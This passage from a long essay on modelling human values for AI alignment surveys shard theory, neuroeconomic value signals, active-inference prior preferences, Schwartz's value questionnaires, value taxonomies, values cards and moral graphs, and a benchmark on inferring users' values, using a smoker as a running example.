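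People have habits like this too. Wendy Wood and her colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. Those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much when it was stale, even though they disliked it. Such habits are harder to create in the laboratory. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and her colleagues reported five failed attempts to make people's responses more habitual by training them for longer. The distinction between habits and aims is secure, but repetition alone may not turn an action guided by an aim into a habit.

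We can now describe the smoker in more detail than a single utility allows:

| In everyday words | Counterpart in the models | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The smell of coffee makes her crave a cigarette | High estimate for a cue, or Berridge's wanting | How hard she will work for a cigarette after smelling coffee |
| She hardly enjoys it | Low liking | Her ratings while she smokes |
| She lights up without noticing | Habit | Whether she still lights up after a change that makes cigarettes taste foul |
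| She is afraid for her health | A plan that looks ahead to later losses | Whether new medical facts change what she does |
| She wishes she didn't want to smoke | None in the standard models | Unclear |

Separating the five is useful, because someone who treats them all as the strength of her preference for smoking will not know whether to offer her a nicotine patch, a different route to work or a leaflet. The last row remains a problem. A modeller could say that the smoker's thoughts about herself have estimates too, so that the thought of smoking scores 5 and the thought of being a person who needs to smoke scores −4. But Watson's objection to Frankfurt would then apply, since we could not tell from the scores why the second thought should have more authority than the first.

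### Which part of the machinery human values are

Several AI safety researchers have tried to identify which part of this system human values are. Kaj Sotala proposed in 2016 that values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function by carrying a feeling that varies with context. On this view, the smoker values her health because the thought of it comes with good feelings, such as the one she gets from imagining climbing a hill without coughing. That feeling summarises what she has learned to expect from being healthy.

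The proposal explains why people can consult their values quickly, and why an ideal can seem attractive one day and hollow the next. Evidence that people often value things without having the feelings would count against it. The depressed Barak may be an example, since he says he values his partnership with Abby but the thought of it may stir no feeling in him. The salt-starved rats show that such a feeling couldn't come only from past reward. Sotala could answer that hunger, salt and mood are all part of the context, but he would then need an independent way to predict which contexts produce which feelings, because otherwise no finding could count against his proposal.

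Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed an alternative, shard theory, in 2022. They hold that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and impulses were active shortly before it arrived. Over the years this produces many separate influences on a person's decisions, called shards, each of which becomes active in situations like those where reward strengthened it. People therefore come to care about the things that led to reward, such as their friends, rather than reward itself. This would explain why many parents would refuse a drug that gave them more reward than their children ever could.

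In shard theory, coffee and the balcony activate one of the smoker's shards, and her doctor's waiting room activates another. This could explain why she hides the packet in the morning and wants it back in the evening without supposing that she discounts the future hyperbolically. Unlike hyperbolic discounting, shard theory predicts that a coffee on the balcony at eight in the morning should weaken her resolve, however far off the evening is. The theory would look wrong if people's motives mostly stayed the same across such changes of setting, or if people who had grown up with very different rewards shared detailed values that only their genes could explain. A weakness is that someone can invent a new shard for any behaviour after seeing it, so the theory needs a way to identify shards in advance.

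Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that human values are mostly linguistic concepts. On his account, people acquire concepts such as justice or dignity largely by hearing and using language, and the concepts pick up positive or negative associations from one another. Basic rewards such as food and warmth influence them only indirectly. This fits the case of the smoker who finds it demeaning to depend on cigarettes, since she probably learned what "demeaning" means from other people and not from any reward. It also explains how an argument can lead someone to adopt a new value within a few hours.

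Huckleberry Finn is an awkward case for Millidge's claim that human values are "linguistic". Huck has learned a moral language in which turning Jim in is right, but his feelings for Jim stop him. People who lose most of their language after a stroke would be a better test. If they remained loyal to the same people and ashamed of the same things, their values could hardly depend on words. Millidge might reply that the concepts survive without the words, which is possible, but then "linguistic" would describe how people first acquire their values, not what those values are.

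Steven Byrnes, who also writes about AI safety and the brain, has pointed out that "human values" can mean different things. It might mean everything a person wants, including the cigarette, a scratch for an itch and the end of a boring meeting. Or it might mean what she would call her deepest values if asked, and hardly anyone would include cigarettes. Shard theory is mainly about the first meaning and Millidge's account mainly about the second, so they could both be roughly right. Sotala's proposal seems too broad if he means the second, since the thought of a cigarette also carries a strong good feeling. A theory of everything a person wants can explain much of what the smoker does, but she would still have to tell us which of her wants she counts as values.

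### Whether the brain has a common scale

Everyone discussed so far in this section assumes that the brain attaches something like a value estimate to things. Many researchers in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make economic choices, also think the brain gives every option a number on a single scale and picks the option with the highest. If they are right, a researcher might one day read off how much the smoker values her health compared with a cigarette.

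Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain probably doesn't put values on a common scale by default. Researchers have most often reported such a scale in the orbitofrontal cortex, the area just above the eyes. By "value" they mean the worth of a single item as one number, comparable across goods of every kind and independent of what else is on offer. Value in this sense differs from the value function, which adds up all future reward.

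They begin by arguing that people don't need such a scale. Someone who has to get across town will choose a car over an orange without working out what either is worth. When options are more alike, people can compare them on one feature, such as price, and go on to another only if the first doesn't settle the choice. Rules like this reproduce many known patterns of choice, including the preference for a sure gain that violates the independence axiom. In laboratory studies, people who can choose what to look at tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next. If they were computing each option's total worth, they would probably look at all the features of one option before moving to another.

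Learning doesn't require the scale either. In an actor-critic model, the critic estimates how much reward to expect from a situation as a whole and computes prediction errors. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action after a positive error and less likely after a negative one. Hayden and Niv give the example of four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so that it always takes the third action. No policy would bring more juice, but the weights don't show that the second action is better than the first or that the fourth is as good as the third.

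Some experiments suggest that people learn in this relative way. In one by Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options won money more often, and separately which of two others lost money less often. When they then had to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, they tended to pick the losing one, although it could only cost them money. It had been the right choice in its own pair, which is what an actor would have learned.

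Recordings from the brain are also less clear than they first appear. In an early study by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a middling reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. These neurons seem to register which option is preferred rather than how much each is worth. Other cells in the area fire less as value rises, and most show no relation to it. Hayden and Niv add that any variable that influences choice, such as attention, will be correlated with value, because researchers infer value from choices. Distinguishing neurons that signal value from neurons that signal preference would require cases where the two differ. Researchers cannot identify such cases because preference is their only measure of value, whereas Regnault had several thermometers to compare.

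Hayden and Niv propose teaching a monkey that each of two pictures predicts 0.1 ml of juice and that a third predicts 0.2 ml. The monkey then sees the first two pictures together for the first time. If its neurons respond just as they do to the third picture, the signal would be harder to explain as something other than value. According to Hayden and Niv, nobody had run this test. Although a positive result would be impressive, a negative one would be hard to interpret, since two pictures may attract more attention than one even if the brain values the juice equally.

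One defense of value signals is that neurons may rescale their responses to the range of rewards on offer, because they can only fire so fast. Palminteri and colleagues explained their own result by value signals that adapt to the context. Hayden and Niv think a preference signal is the simpler explanation of the recordings, but they accept that valuation models with rescaling can account for some of the effects on choice.

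Some evidence also goes beyond correlation. In 2020 Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues reported that when monkeys chose between two juices offered together, a weak electric current in the orbitofrontal cortex shifted their choices towards the juice whose offers covered the wider range of values. This would be expected if neurons rescale their responses to the range on offer, because the same extra firing would then represent a larger amount of value. In a separate experiment, a stronger current made the monkeys' choices more erratic. In an interview on the BJKS Podcast, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa takes this work to show that value signals in this area help to cause choices. It does show that activity there affects choices, and a current that merely drew attention to one of the juices would not obviously favour the one with the wider range. But two juices are much more alike than health and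 a cigarette, so the work doesn't show that one scale covers everything people choose between.

Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, describe an emerging view that lies between these positions. They point out that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between rewards they have already experienced. It may instead represent how a task or environment is organised, which a brain needs to predict outcomes, including how good they will be. This fits the difference between habit and planning, because damage to the area mainly disrupts behaviour that depends on an outcome's current worth.

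Hayden and Niv allow that the brain can calculate value when it has to, for instance when two options are close and the choice matters, but they deny that it normally chooses this way. If they are right, the smoker may never have compared her health with a cigarette on any scale until a researcher asked her to. Even if researchers do find a common scale, it will measure only what moves her to choose. Hayden and Niv say they are concerned with wanting and not with liking, and neither is the same as what she considers important.

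### Desires as stubborn predictions

According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and compares the prediction with the input it receives. It can reduce an error by revising the prediction or by acting to make the prediction come true. For example, someone who reaches for a mug first predicts the sensations of having her hand on it, and her muscles then move until her sensations match the prediction. A prediction's precision is the weight the brain gives it relative to incoming evidence, and predictions with higher precision are harder to revise.

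Some of the theory's leading advocates conclude that the brain needs no desires, because predictions can play the same role. This is an even bolder simplification than the desire-as-belief thesis, which tied desire to a belief about what is good rather than about what will happen. Critics reply with the dark room problem. A creature that only wanted to avoid prediction errors could go into a dark, silent room, predict darkness and silence, and stay there until it starved.

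In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum show that the literature contains two theories that deal with this problem differently. In the one they call optimistic, the brain keeps predicting that things will go well for it, even when the evidence is against it. It predicts a full stomach, so hunger in the dark room produces an error that it can remove only by leaving to find food. In this theory, beliefs and desires are a single kind of state, and a desire is a prediction too precise for evidence to change.

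The philosopher Colin Klein has objected that such predictions can't both resist change and be open to learning. Suppose a man drinks because he predicts that he drinks water when he is thirsty. That prediction has to survive long periods in which he is thirsty and finds no water, or it would stop motivating him. But if he hears that the water is contaminated, it has to change at once. One could add "unless the water is contaminated" to the prediction, but the list of exceptions would be endless. It is simpler to say that his beliefs about thirst and taps haven't changed, but he no longer wants this water.

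Yon and colleagues also argue that giving more weight (precision) to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. If one state both predicts that the hand is on the mug and moves it there, the brain should barely be able to detect where the hand really is during the reach. Yet people notice and correct a reach that goes wrong halfway. They accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish what is likely from what is valuable, but doubt that this could be true of every level.

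The smoker presents the same difficulty in everyday life. She smokes on 19 evenings out of 20, and she knows it. This afternoon she can strongly want to get through the evening without a cigarette and still expect to fail. On the optimistic theory, she would have to predict with great confidence that she won't smoke. The philosopher Andy Clark has defended reducing desires to predictions by treating them as predictions about what a person would experience if they acted in a certain way, with weights that vary from case to case. But something must then give "I don't smoke tonight" more weight than all her experience, and Junker and colleagues suspect that this brings desire back into the theory.

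Dewhurst (2017), in *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, agrees that predictive processing fits badly with the idea that beliefs and desires are separate items in the head, but doubts that this should worry ordinary speakers. Its predictions come in degrees, many of them concern details such as edges and patches of light, and the same state both describes the world and drives action. But he thinks folk psychology was never a theory of such details. When a colleague walks towards the office fridge, he can predict that she will take out some chocolate and offer him a piece, because he knows that she is hungry and kind. "She is kind" describes a broad pattern in her behaviour, and it can be true however her brain produces that pattern.

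Dewhurst also stresses that people use this kind of talk to change one another. Someone whose friends call her generous may feel pressure to live up to it. A smoker who tells everyone that she has given up is partly describing herself and partly trying to make the description true, a good example of a self-fulfilling prediction. He concludes that scientists may have to revise their use of words like "desire" but that nobody needs to give up the everyday use. This seems right about kindness, but it is less satisfying for wanting without liking or for habits that outlive their purpose, where people seem to learn about their own desires by finding out how the brain works.

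### Desires as prior preferences

Junker and colleagues call one version preference predictive processing and trace it to a 2015 paper by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues. This version represents what the agent seeks separately from what it believes. The agent stores its beliefs in two tables of probabilities, A and B. A gives the observations to expect in each state of the world, and B gives the states that each action leads to. A third table, C, holds the agent's prior preferences, a probability distribution over outcomes that represents what it seeks.

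Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red but finds only blue. It learns to expect blue, so A changes, but C still encodes a preference for red. The agent therefore believes it will see blue while wanting to see red, which the optimistic agent can't do. They conclude that the entries in C are effectively desires. Theorists often call these entries prior beliefs, but in a technical sense of "belief" that covers any probability distribution.

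The agent compares policies, which are sequences of actions, by their expected free energy. In words, this is ambiguity plus risk. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observations will be even when the agent knows what state the world is in. Risk is how far the outcomes it expects from a policy differ from the outcomes it prefers. In symbols, the expected free energy of a policy π at one future moment is

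G(π) = E[H(P(o | s))] + D(Q(s | π) ‖ P\*(s))

Here s is a state of the world and o is an observation. Q(s | π) is the probability the agent gives to s if it follows π, and P\*(s) is the probability of s under its prior preference. H measures the uncertainty of a distribution, and E averages it over the states the agent expects. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all states of Q × ln(Q / P\*), and is 0 when the two distributions are the same. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, also subtract terms for novelty, so that the agent favours policies that would teach it how the world works. If the choice depends only on this forward-looking score, the probability of choosing a policy is proportional to exp(−G(π)), much as inverse planning makes it proportional to exp(β × U).

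Suppose the smoker's prior preference gives 0.9 to a relieved craving and 0.1 to an unrelieved one. She thinks a cigarette would bring relief with probability 0.95, while without one the craving would pass with probability 0.2. If ambiguity is the same for both and there is nothing new to learn, then

- the risk of smoking is 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.9) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.1) ≈ 0.02
- the risk of abstaining is 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.1) ≈ 1.36.

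She therefore smokes with a probability of about 0.79. A cigarette certain to bring relief would have a risk of ln(1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.11, which is worse than 0.02. Risk is lowest when the predicted outcomes match the whole preferred distribution, including its 0.1 chance of no relief. Nobody who craves a cigarette hopes for a small chance that it won't work, so the numbers in C can't simply measure how much she wants each outcome.

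It is also unclear where the preferences come from. In simulations by Sajid and colleagues, an agent learns its preferences by Bayesian updating, so it comes to prefer whatever it observes most often. In an environment with more obstacles than goals, it learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare the agent to a traveller who orders at random in an Italian village, eats spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and decides that he must love spaghetti. The smoker would likewise conclude from smoking on 19 evenings out of 20 that she prefers to smoke. Junker and colleagues think that C needs its own learning rule, perhaps one borrowed from reinforcement learning. Without one, desires would follow beliefs, and the problems of the optimistic version would return.

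Two papers show that the matter isn't settled. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, state that the framework preserves the distinction between beliefs and desires, with desires as the logarithms of prior preferences. Friston is a co-author, although he also co-wrote a 2020 paper that denied any essential difference between the two. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, does not use expected free energy and uses a single measure of divergence for both perception and action. His account is closer to the optimistic version, because his agent acts to fulfil predictions about its future sensations, and these come from the same model that holds its knowledge of the world.

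In practice, a designer usually writes the preferences down in advance. Torresan and colleagues tested how much the way she writes them matters. Their simulated agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one. A hard goal put nearly all the preference on one square, while a soft goal also gave some to nearby squares. Half the agents also had intermediate goals for each step along a route. There were ten agents of each type, and each made 200 attempts.

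| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard goals, with intermediate goals | All ten succeed on every attempt from the eighth onwards |
| Soft goals, with intermediate goals | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout |
| Hard or soft goal, no intermediate goals | A sharp drop around attempt 50, then at least six of the ten succeed on most attempts |

Agents without intermediate goals learned more about the grid, including all six shortest routes, so they might cope better if one route were blocked. But they also came to favour some policies that don't reach the goal. Torresan and colleagues trace this to the risk term. If the preference gives 0.92 to the goal and 0.01 to each of the other eight squares, a policy that the agent is sure will end on a wrong square has a risk of ln(1 / 0.01) ≈ 4.6. A policy it has hardly tried, and which it thinks could equally well end on any square,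 has a risk of only about 1.9. The agent therefore rates an unfamiliar policy above one it knows to be wrong, mostly because a spread-out expectation is closer to the preferred distribution than a confident expectation of a wrong square.

This can be useful because it makes the agent try new things, but an observer who inferred its preferences from its behaviour might conclude that it wanted to be on the wrong squares. Torresan and colleagues say that specifying prior preferences amounts to designing a reward function. They cite a proof that, with a suitable form of planning, an agent that minimises expected free energy also maximises reward if its preference for each state is proportional to the exponential of the reward there. The logarithm of the preference is then the reward on a different scale. A designer modelling the smoker this way would have to decide how much of the preference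 to give to an evening without cigarettes, and could base that number on the smoker's craving or her judgement.

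## Questionnaires, taxonomies and values written in words

A modeller who wants to know what the smoker values could ask her. Psychologists have done this for decades with questionnaires. More recently, computer scientists have written values down as diagrams that a program can check, and as short descriptions that people can recognise as their own. All of these methods use everyday words such as "fairness" and "tradition", but some preserve more than others of what people mean when they use those words.

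### Nineteen values in a circle

The most widely used questionnaires come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Personal Values Associated with Prosocial Decisions* quotes his definition of values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" in someone's life. A trans-situational goal is one that matters in many kinds of situation, such as enjoying life, rather than in one kind, such as getting a good seat at the opera. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz also describes values as beliefs that are inseparable from feeling. His concept therefore combines a person's goals, principles, beliefs and cares, which everyday talk can separate.

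The theory originally had ten values, and a later version has 19, arranged in four groups. Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism) lies opposite conservation (including security, conformity and tradition). Self-enhancement (mainly achievement and power) lies opposite self-transcendence (benevolence towards people one is close to, and a wider concern for humanity and nature).

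*An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* describes the questionnaire for the 19 values. Respondents read 57 short portraits of an imaginary person of their own gender, such as "It is important to her to care for nature". They rate how similar they are to that person, from 1 (not at all like me) to 6 (very much like me). Each value's score is the average of the ratings for its three portraits.

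Schwartz is interested in how important a value is compared with a person's other values, so researchers often subtract that person's average rating across all the portraits from their score for each value. Suppose Carla gives each nature portrait a 5 and averages 4 over the whole questionnaire. Dana gives each nature portrait a 6 but averages 5.8, because she rates nearly everything highly. After the subtraction, Carla's nature score is 1 and Dana's is 0.2. Nature ranks higher among Carla's values than among Dana's, but it doesn't follow that Carla cares about it more than Dana does.

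*Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* explains how Schwartz and his colleague Bilsky arrived at the circle. They used a statistical method that places values on a map, with the most positively correlated values closest together, and the values formed a circle. People who rate tradition highly tend to rate conformity highly too, and stimulation lower. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports support for the theory from 82 countries and finds that average ratings rank the values in a similar order in most societies.

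Schwartz (2022) concludes that people everywhere experience conflict between opposite groups of values. The circle is limited evidence for this because it describes correlations across many people, and a person may love both her village's old festivals and parachuting without feeling torn. Subtracting each person's average from her 19 scores also forces some values to correlate negatively, because the adjusted scores must add up to zero. When the adjusted scores all vary by about the same amount, the average correlation between two values must be about −1/18, whether or not anyone feels a conflict. But the subtraction can't explain why tradition ends up opposite stimulation and not next to it.

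### From scores to behaviour

Researchers often check a questionnaire with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. It is close to 1 if people's answers to the items for one value rise and fall together, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, alpha ranged from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for care for nature. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports alphas below 0.50 for humility in most age groups. Schwartz and a colleague suggest that humility belongs partly to conservation and partly to self-transcendence, so three portraits can't capture it.

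Short versions of the questionnaire can be much less reliable. *From Human Needs to Value-Driven Preferences*, a study of food buyers, reports an alpha of 0.07 for conformity and 0.01 for tradition, with two items each. A person's answer to one tradition item was almost no help in predicting their answer to the other. Alpha is higher for the four large groups, between 0.81 and 0.90 in *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, partly because it tends to rise with the number of items. Even a high alpha doesn't settle Cronbach and Meehl's question, since items can correlate with one another and still measure something other than a value.

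Values have some connection with behaviour. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior* cites studies that link values to many specific acts, which show the same circular pattern as the values. But according to *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, Anat Bardi and Schwartz found that tradition was strongly related to the behaviour that expresses it, while security was only marginally related. Perhaps this is because people keep old customs mainly if they care about tradition, whereas nearly everyone locks the front door. The same source reports that Turkish people value equality as much as people elsewhere do, but value equality between men and women less. So two people with the same score for equality may behave differently.

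*Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes an experiment in which participants read about imaginary situations and chose between two actions that expressed different values. Participants' values were related to their choices, but had no effect once the researchers accounted for how attractive participants found each action. Values may still matter by making an action attractive, but someone who only wanted to predict the choice would do better to ask how attractive each action seems. Researchers also often rely on people's reports of their own behaviour, and someone who likes to think of herself as generous may exaggerate both how much she values generosity and how often she acts generously.

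A score represents importance as a single number, and people can arrive at the same number for different reasons. Suppose the smoker reads a portrait of someone who thinks it important to protect her health, and answers 5. She might give that answer because she cares about her lungs, because she holds a principle that parents should stay well for their children, or because her ideal is to be a person who never needs a cigarette. When she next lights one, she might feel frightened in the first case, guilty in the second and mildly disappointed in the third.

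The scores also leave out how people treat a value when it conflicts with another. The magistrate who won't hear her nephew's case might give the top rating to both family and fairness, and the ratings wouldn't show that fairness settles the matter for her however much she loves him. The retired man's allotment doesn't appear at all, because gardening isn't one of the 19 values, and he could enjoy it for nature, pleasure or independence.

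### A fair share of the chores

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, try to make values exact enough for a program to reason about. They arrange values in a diagram called a value taxonomy, with arrows from general values to more specific ones. A specific value can come under several general ones. For example, equal treatment comes under both equality and social justice. The items at the bottom are properties, which are conditions a program can check. They write a taxonomy as V = (N, E, I), where N is the set of values and properties, E is the set of arrows, and I assigns importance. In their examples, importance runs from −1 (opposed to the value) to 1 (of the utmost importance).

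The main example is uHelp, an app that people use to ask for help with things like borrowing chairs for a party. A group of single parents in Barcelona thought fairness meant that nobody should keep asking for help without offering any. That rule would have been wrong for a community that supports older people, who should feel free to ask without volunteering. There, fairness meant spreading the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy can include both meanings under "fairness", and each community gives an importance of 0 to any property it considers irrelevant. A questionnaire could miss this difference, because both communities might have given fairness a 6.

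People rarely want to assign a number to every item, so a program fills in the gaps using the rule that a general value's importance must equal the average importance of the items directly below it. Osman and d'Inverno argue that a value's importance should fall within the range set by those items. But a group may care a lot about fairness and hardly mind which of several fair arrangements it adopts. If it gives each arrangement an importance of 0.2, the rule gives fairness 0.2 as well.

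To see how the model measures alignment, suppose that Jo, Mia and Tom share a flat and have 12 chores a week. Jo has 20 free hours, and the other two have 10 each. Under "fairness" they list two properties: that everyone does the same number of chores (importance 0.4), and that chores are in proportion to free time (importance 0.8). Fairness therefore has an importance of 0.6. They measure how far a rota satisfies a property by the fraction of chores that would not have to change hands to satisfy it fully. The proposed formula is

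alignment = sum of (importance × satisfaction) / number of properties

| Chores for Jo, Mia and Tom | Equal numbers | In proportion to free time | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 3 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

With the first rota, Jo would have to hand over two of the 12 chores to make the numbers equal, so the rota satisfies that property to degree 10/12, or 0.83. Its alignment is (0.4 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 1) / 2 = 0.57, slightly better than the second rota's.

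The flatmates could add a third property, that everyone has agreed to the rota, with an importance of 0.2. If they all agree to the first rota, its alignment falls from 0.57 to 0.44, although it now meets one more condition of fairness. The formula divides by the number of properties, so a minor property lowers the average even when the flatmates satisfy it completely. Dividing by the total importance instead would raise the score slightly, from 0.94 to 0.95. Osman and d'Inverno's own example has the same problem. They give two properties importances of 1 and 0.5 and satisfactions of 0.5 and 0.9, for an alignment of 0.475. A community that satisfied both properties completely would get only 0.75. They present the formula as a simple option and allow for others, so this is easy to fix.

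Turning a value into a property is harder. Osman and d'Inverno want to discourage people who constantly ask for help and never offer it, but their formula is satisfied when a user's requests divided by her offers is more than 1. Someone who asks ten times and offers once therefore passes, while someone who asks once and offers ten times fails. This is presumably a slip. Anyone who understands the everyday word "fairness" can see it, but the program couldn't detect it, because the property is its only definition of fairness for that community.

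People also need the everyday word to improve a property that works as intended. Osman and d'Inverno imagine an earlier version that counted how often a user had been chosen to help. Some people volunteered again and again without being chosen, so they could never ask for help themselves. The community could recognise this as unfair only because its members understood fairness in a way that the property didn't capture.

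### What people attend to

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, still describe values in words but make the words more specific. Starting from Taylor's account of strong evaluation, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely instrumental. Suppose a man is looking for a restaurant where he can reconnect with an old friend. He wants it to be open and to be a place where they can talk intimately. Only the second criterion expresses a value, because it concerns something he cherishes beyond the choice of restaurant.

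A values card records one value, with a title, a short summary and a list of things the person attends to when choosing. An item belongs on the list only if the person considers attending to it part of living well. "Honesty" can become several cards, because one person attends to doubts about her evidence, another to how a listener might misunderstand her, and another to whether her words feel true as she speaks. A questionnaire might give all three people the same score for honesty.

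The cards could also distinguish Taylor's two smokers. The one who finds her dependence demeaning might attend to the moments when a craving makes her leave a conversation, while the other's concern about the price would probably not count as a value. Huckleberry Finn is a harder case. If an interviewer asked Huck what he noticed when he decided to help Jim, he might describe Jim's kindness to him, which no rating of racial equality would reveal. But he thinks helping Jim was wrong, so he might deny that attending to such things is part of living well, and the card would then leave out what he values.

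Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 people, chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to handle a son who won't do his homework, and a third person asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The language model GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If participants began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices they had made themselves. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

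GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who stop choosing by one value and start choosing by another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers count a new value as wiser if it clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two cards for that kind of situation. They call the result a moral graph. They found the wisest values with PageRank, an algorithm that ranks a card highly if people judge it wiser than other highly ranked cards.

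The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. 89.1% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. "Informed Autonomy" was the value most often put forward by women who had had or considered an abortion. It rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. They take this as some evidence that the method can find relevant experience without anyone choosing experts beforehand.

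The high approval shows that people were happy to call the cards their own, but the cards may not have described them accurately, since few people would reject a sympathetic, well-written account of what they care about. A harder test would be to ask participants a month later to pick their own card from several equally attractive ones, or to see whether their card predicts a choice they make.

The graph also looks more coherent than the evidence justifies. The researchers found only one small cycle, where following the arrows leads back to the starting card. But 85 cards form 3,570 pairs and the graph has only 100 arrows, so a cycle had few chances to appear. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the judgements. They could test this by writing equally persuasive stories about the reverse changes.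 If participants approved of those too, the arrows would mostly reflect the quality of the writing.

### Thick models of value

The three creators of the cards also co-wrote a broader proposal, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, December 2025). *Full-Stack Alignment* argues for "thick models of value", which would represent values with more structure than either a ranking of preferences or ordinary text. Text can leave too much open. Suppose an AI system is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers could count as helpful, but so could refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers.

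A thick model should distinguish values from addictions, fads and slogans, represent what groups value together, and give guidance in new situations. Edelman and colleagues propose to achieve this by limiting what can count as a value, without deciding which values people should hold. They describe four kinds of limit:

- A value must have the right topic or format. The cards, for instance, exclude criteria that are merely instrumental.
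- It must be connected to real practices, as a norm is when a community accepts it and uses it to cooperate.
- It must pass some basic test of fitness. Honesty might pass because it is useful to many people in many situations.
- It must improve on another value, for example by correcting an omission. Respect might improve on both honesty and tact by explaining when each should come first.

Edelman and colleagues compare these limits to a grammar, or to a type system in programming. A type system stops a program from adding a number to a word, using a rule that a computer applies the same way every time. The paper contains no comparable rule to stop "The AI should be fun" from counting as a value, although it cites this as an example of a principle too vague to use. Some of the work it builds on has exact mathematics, including models in which agents learn a group's norms from shared behaviour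 that individual desires don't explain. But the paper doesn't combine these parts into one formal model, and it leaves open the formal properties of methods for combining people's values. In its own comparison, the paper describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

The proposal is therefore best understood as a list of what an exact model of values would need. An experiment can show that someone violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but the thick models don't yet offer anything as specific. The cards leave less open than a slogan does, but somebody still has to interpret them.

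Language models don't yet interpret values in text very consistently. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, had several models score how strongly texts supported or opposed Schwartz's values, from −10 to 10. In 48% of cases, the models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value. This fell to 29% when they ranked texts against one another instead, so comparisons seem to be more consistent than absolute scores.

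### A value or its companion

Even a well-described value can be hard to recognise in someone's choices if the options they choose always share some other feature. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who explain her options carefully, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant that noticed only their speciality might recommend a family doctor who explains nothing. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models pick up the value or the other feature from such choices.

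The researchers took values from Schwartz's theory and from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic duties, and paired them with surface features that most people consider unimportant. For example, a model reads about a user who always chooses AI systems that avoid harm and use formal language over systems that promote justice and use informal language. After 5, 20 or 40 such choices, the researchers swap the language styles, and the model predicts whether the user will prefer an informal system that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. The score is the proportion of predictions that follow the value.

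Nine models scored 0.30 on average, and all of them scored below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Large models did slightly worse than small ones overall. Telling the models explicitly to follow the underlying value raised the average to 0.33, but asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. Scores also varied by value, and the score for tradition was 0.51. The models, which include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3, date from 2024 and 2025, so the average may not hold for their successors.

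A model can score low without misreading the examples, because the value and the surface feature always occur together and the choices fit both explanations equally well. By Bayes' rule, the choices then don't change the relative probability of the two explanations, whether there are 5 examples or 40. The scores hardly changed with the number of examples, so the benchmark seems to measure what the models assume people care about before the models are shown any choices. Someone who has picked a formal assistant 40 times may simply like formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and that they deliberately created a worst case.

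It would help to know how well people can infer a user's value from the choices alone. In one check, people who were told which value a user preferred predicted the intended choice 91% of the time. In another, people matched options to their labels with 98% accuracy. Because people had the labels in both checks, the results show only that the options fit their descriptions. Language models also did well when they had the labels. If people without the labels scored 0.35, a score of 0.30 would hardly suggest a special weakness in the models.

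A high score wouldn't show that a model understood what someone valued, either. Ashkinaze and colleagues follow Frankfurt in describing deep values as second-order desires, but their imaginary users have only a record of choices. That record leaves out the users' reasons, as the two shopkeepers' rankings did. A model could score 1 by recognising words associated with justice and giving them priority over words about style. To test more than word recognition, the examples would have to include why users chose as they did and what they regret.

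## How much formal languages for goals can express

Values described in everyday words are easy for people to understand but hard for a program to check. Researchers in reinforcement learning start instead with formal languages for goals, most of them precise enough for a program to use, and prove what each one can and can't express. Their proofs give an exact account of part of the trade-off between expressive power and measurement.

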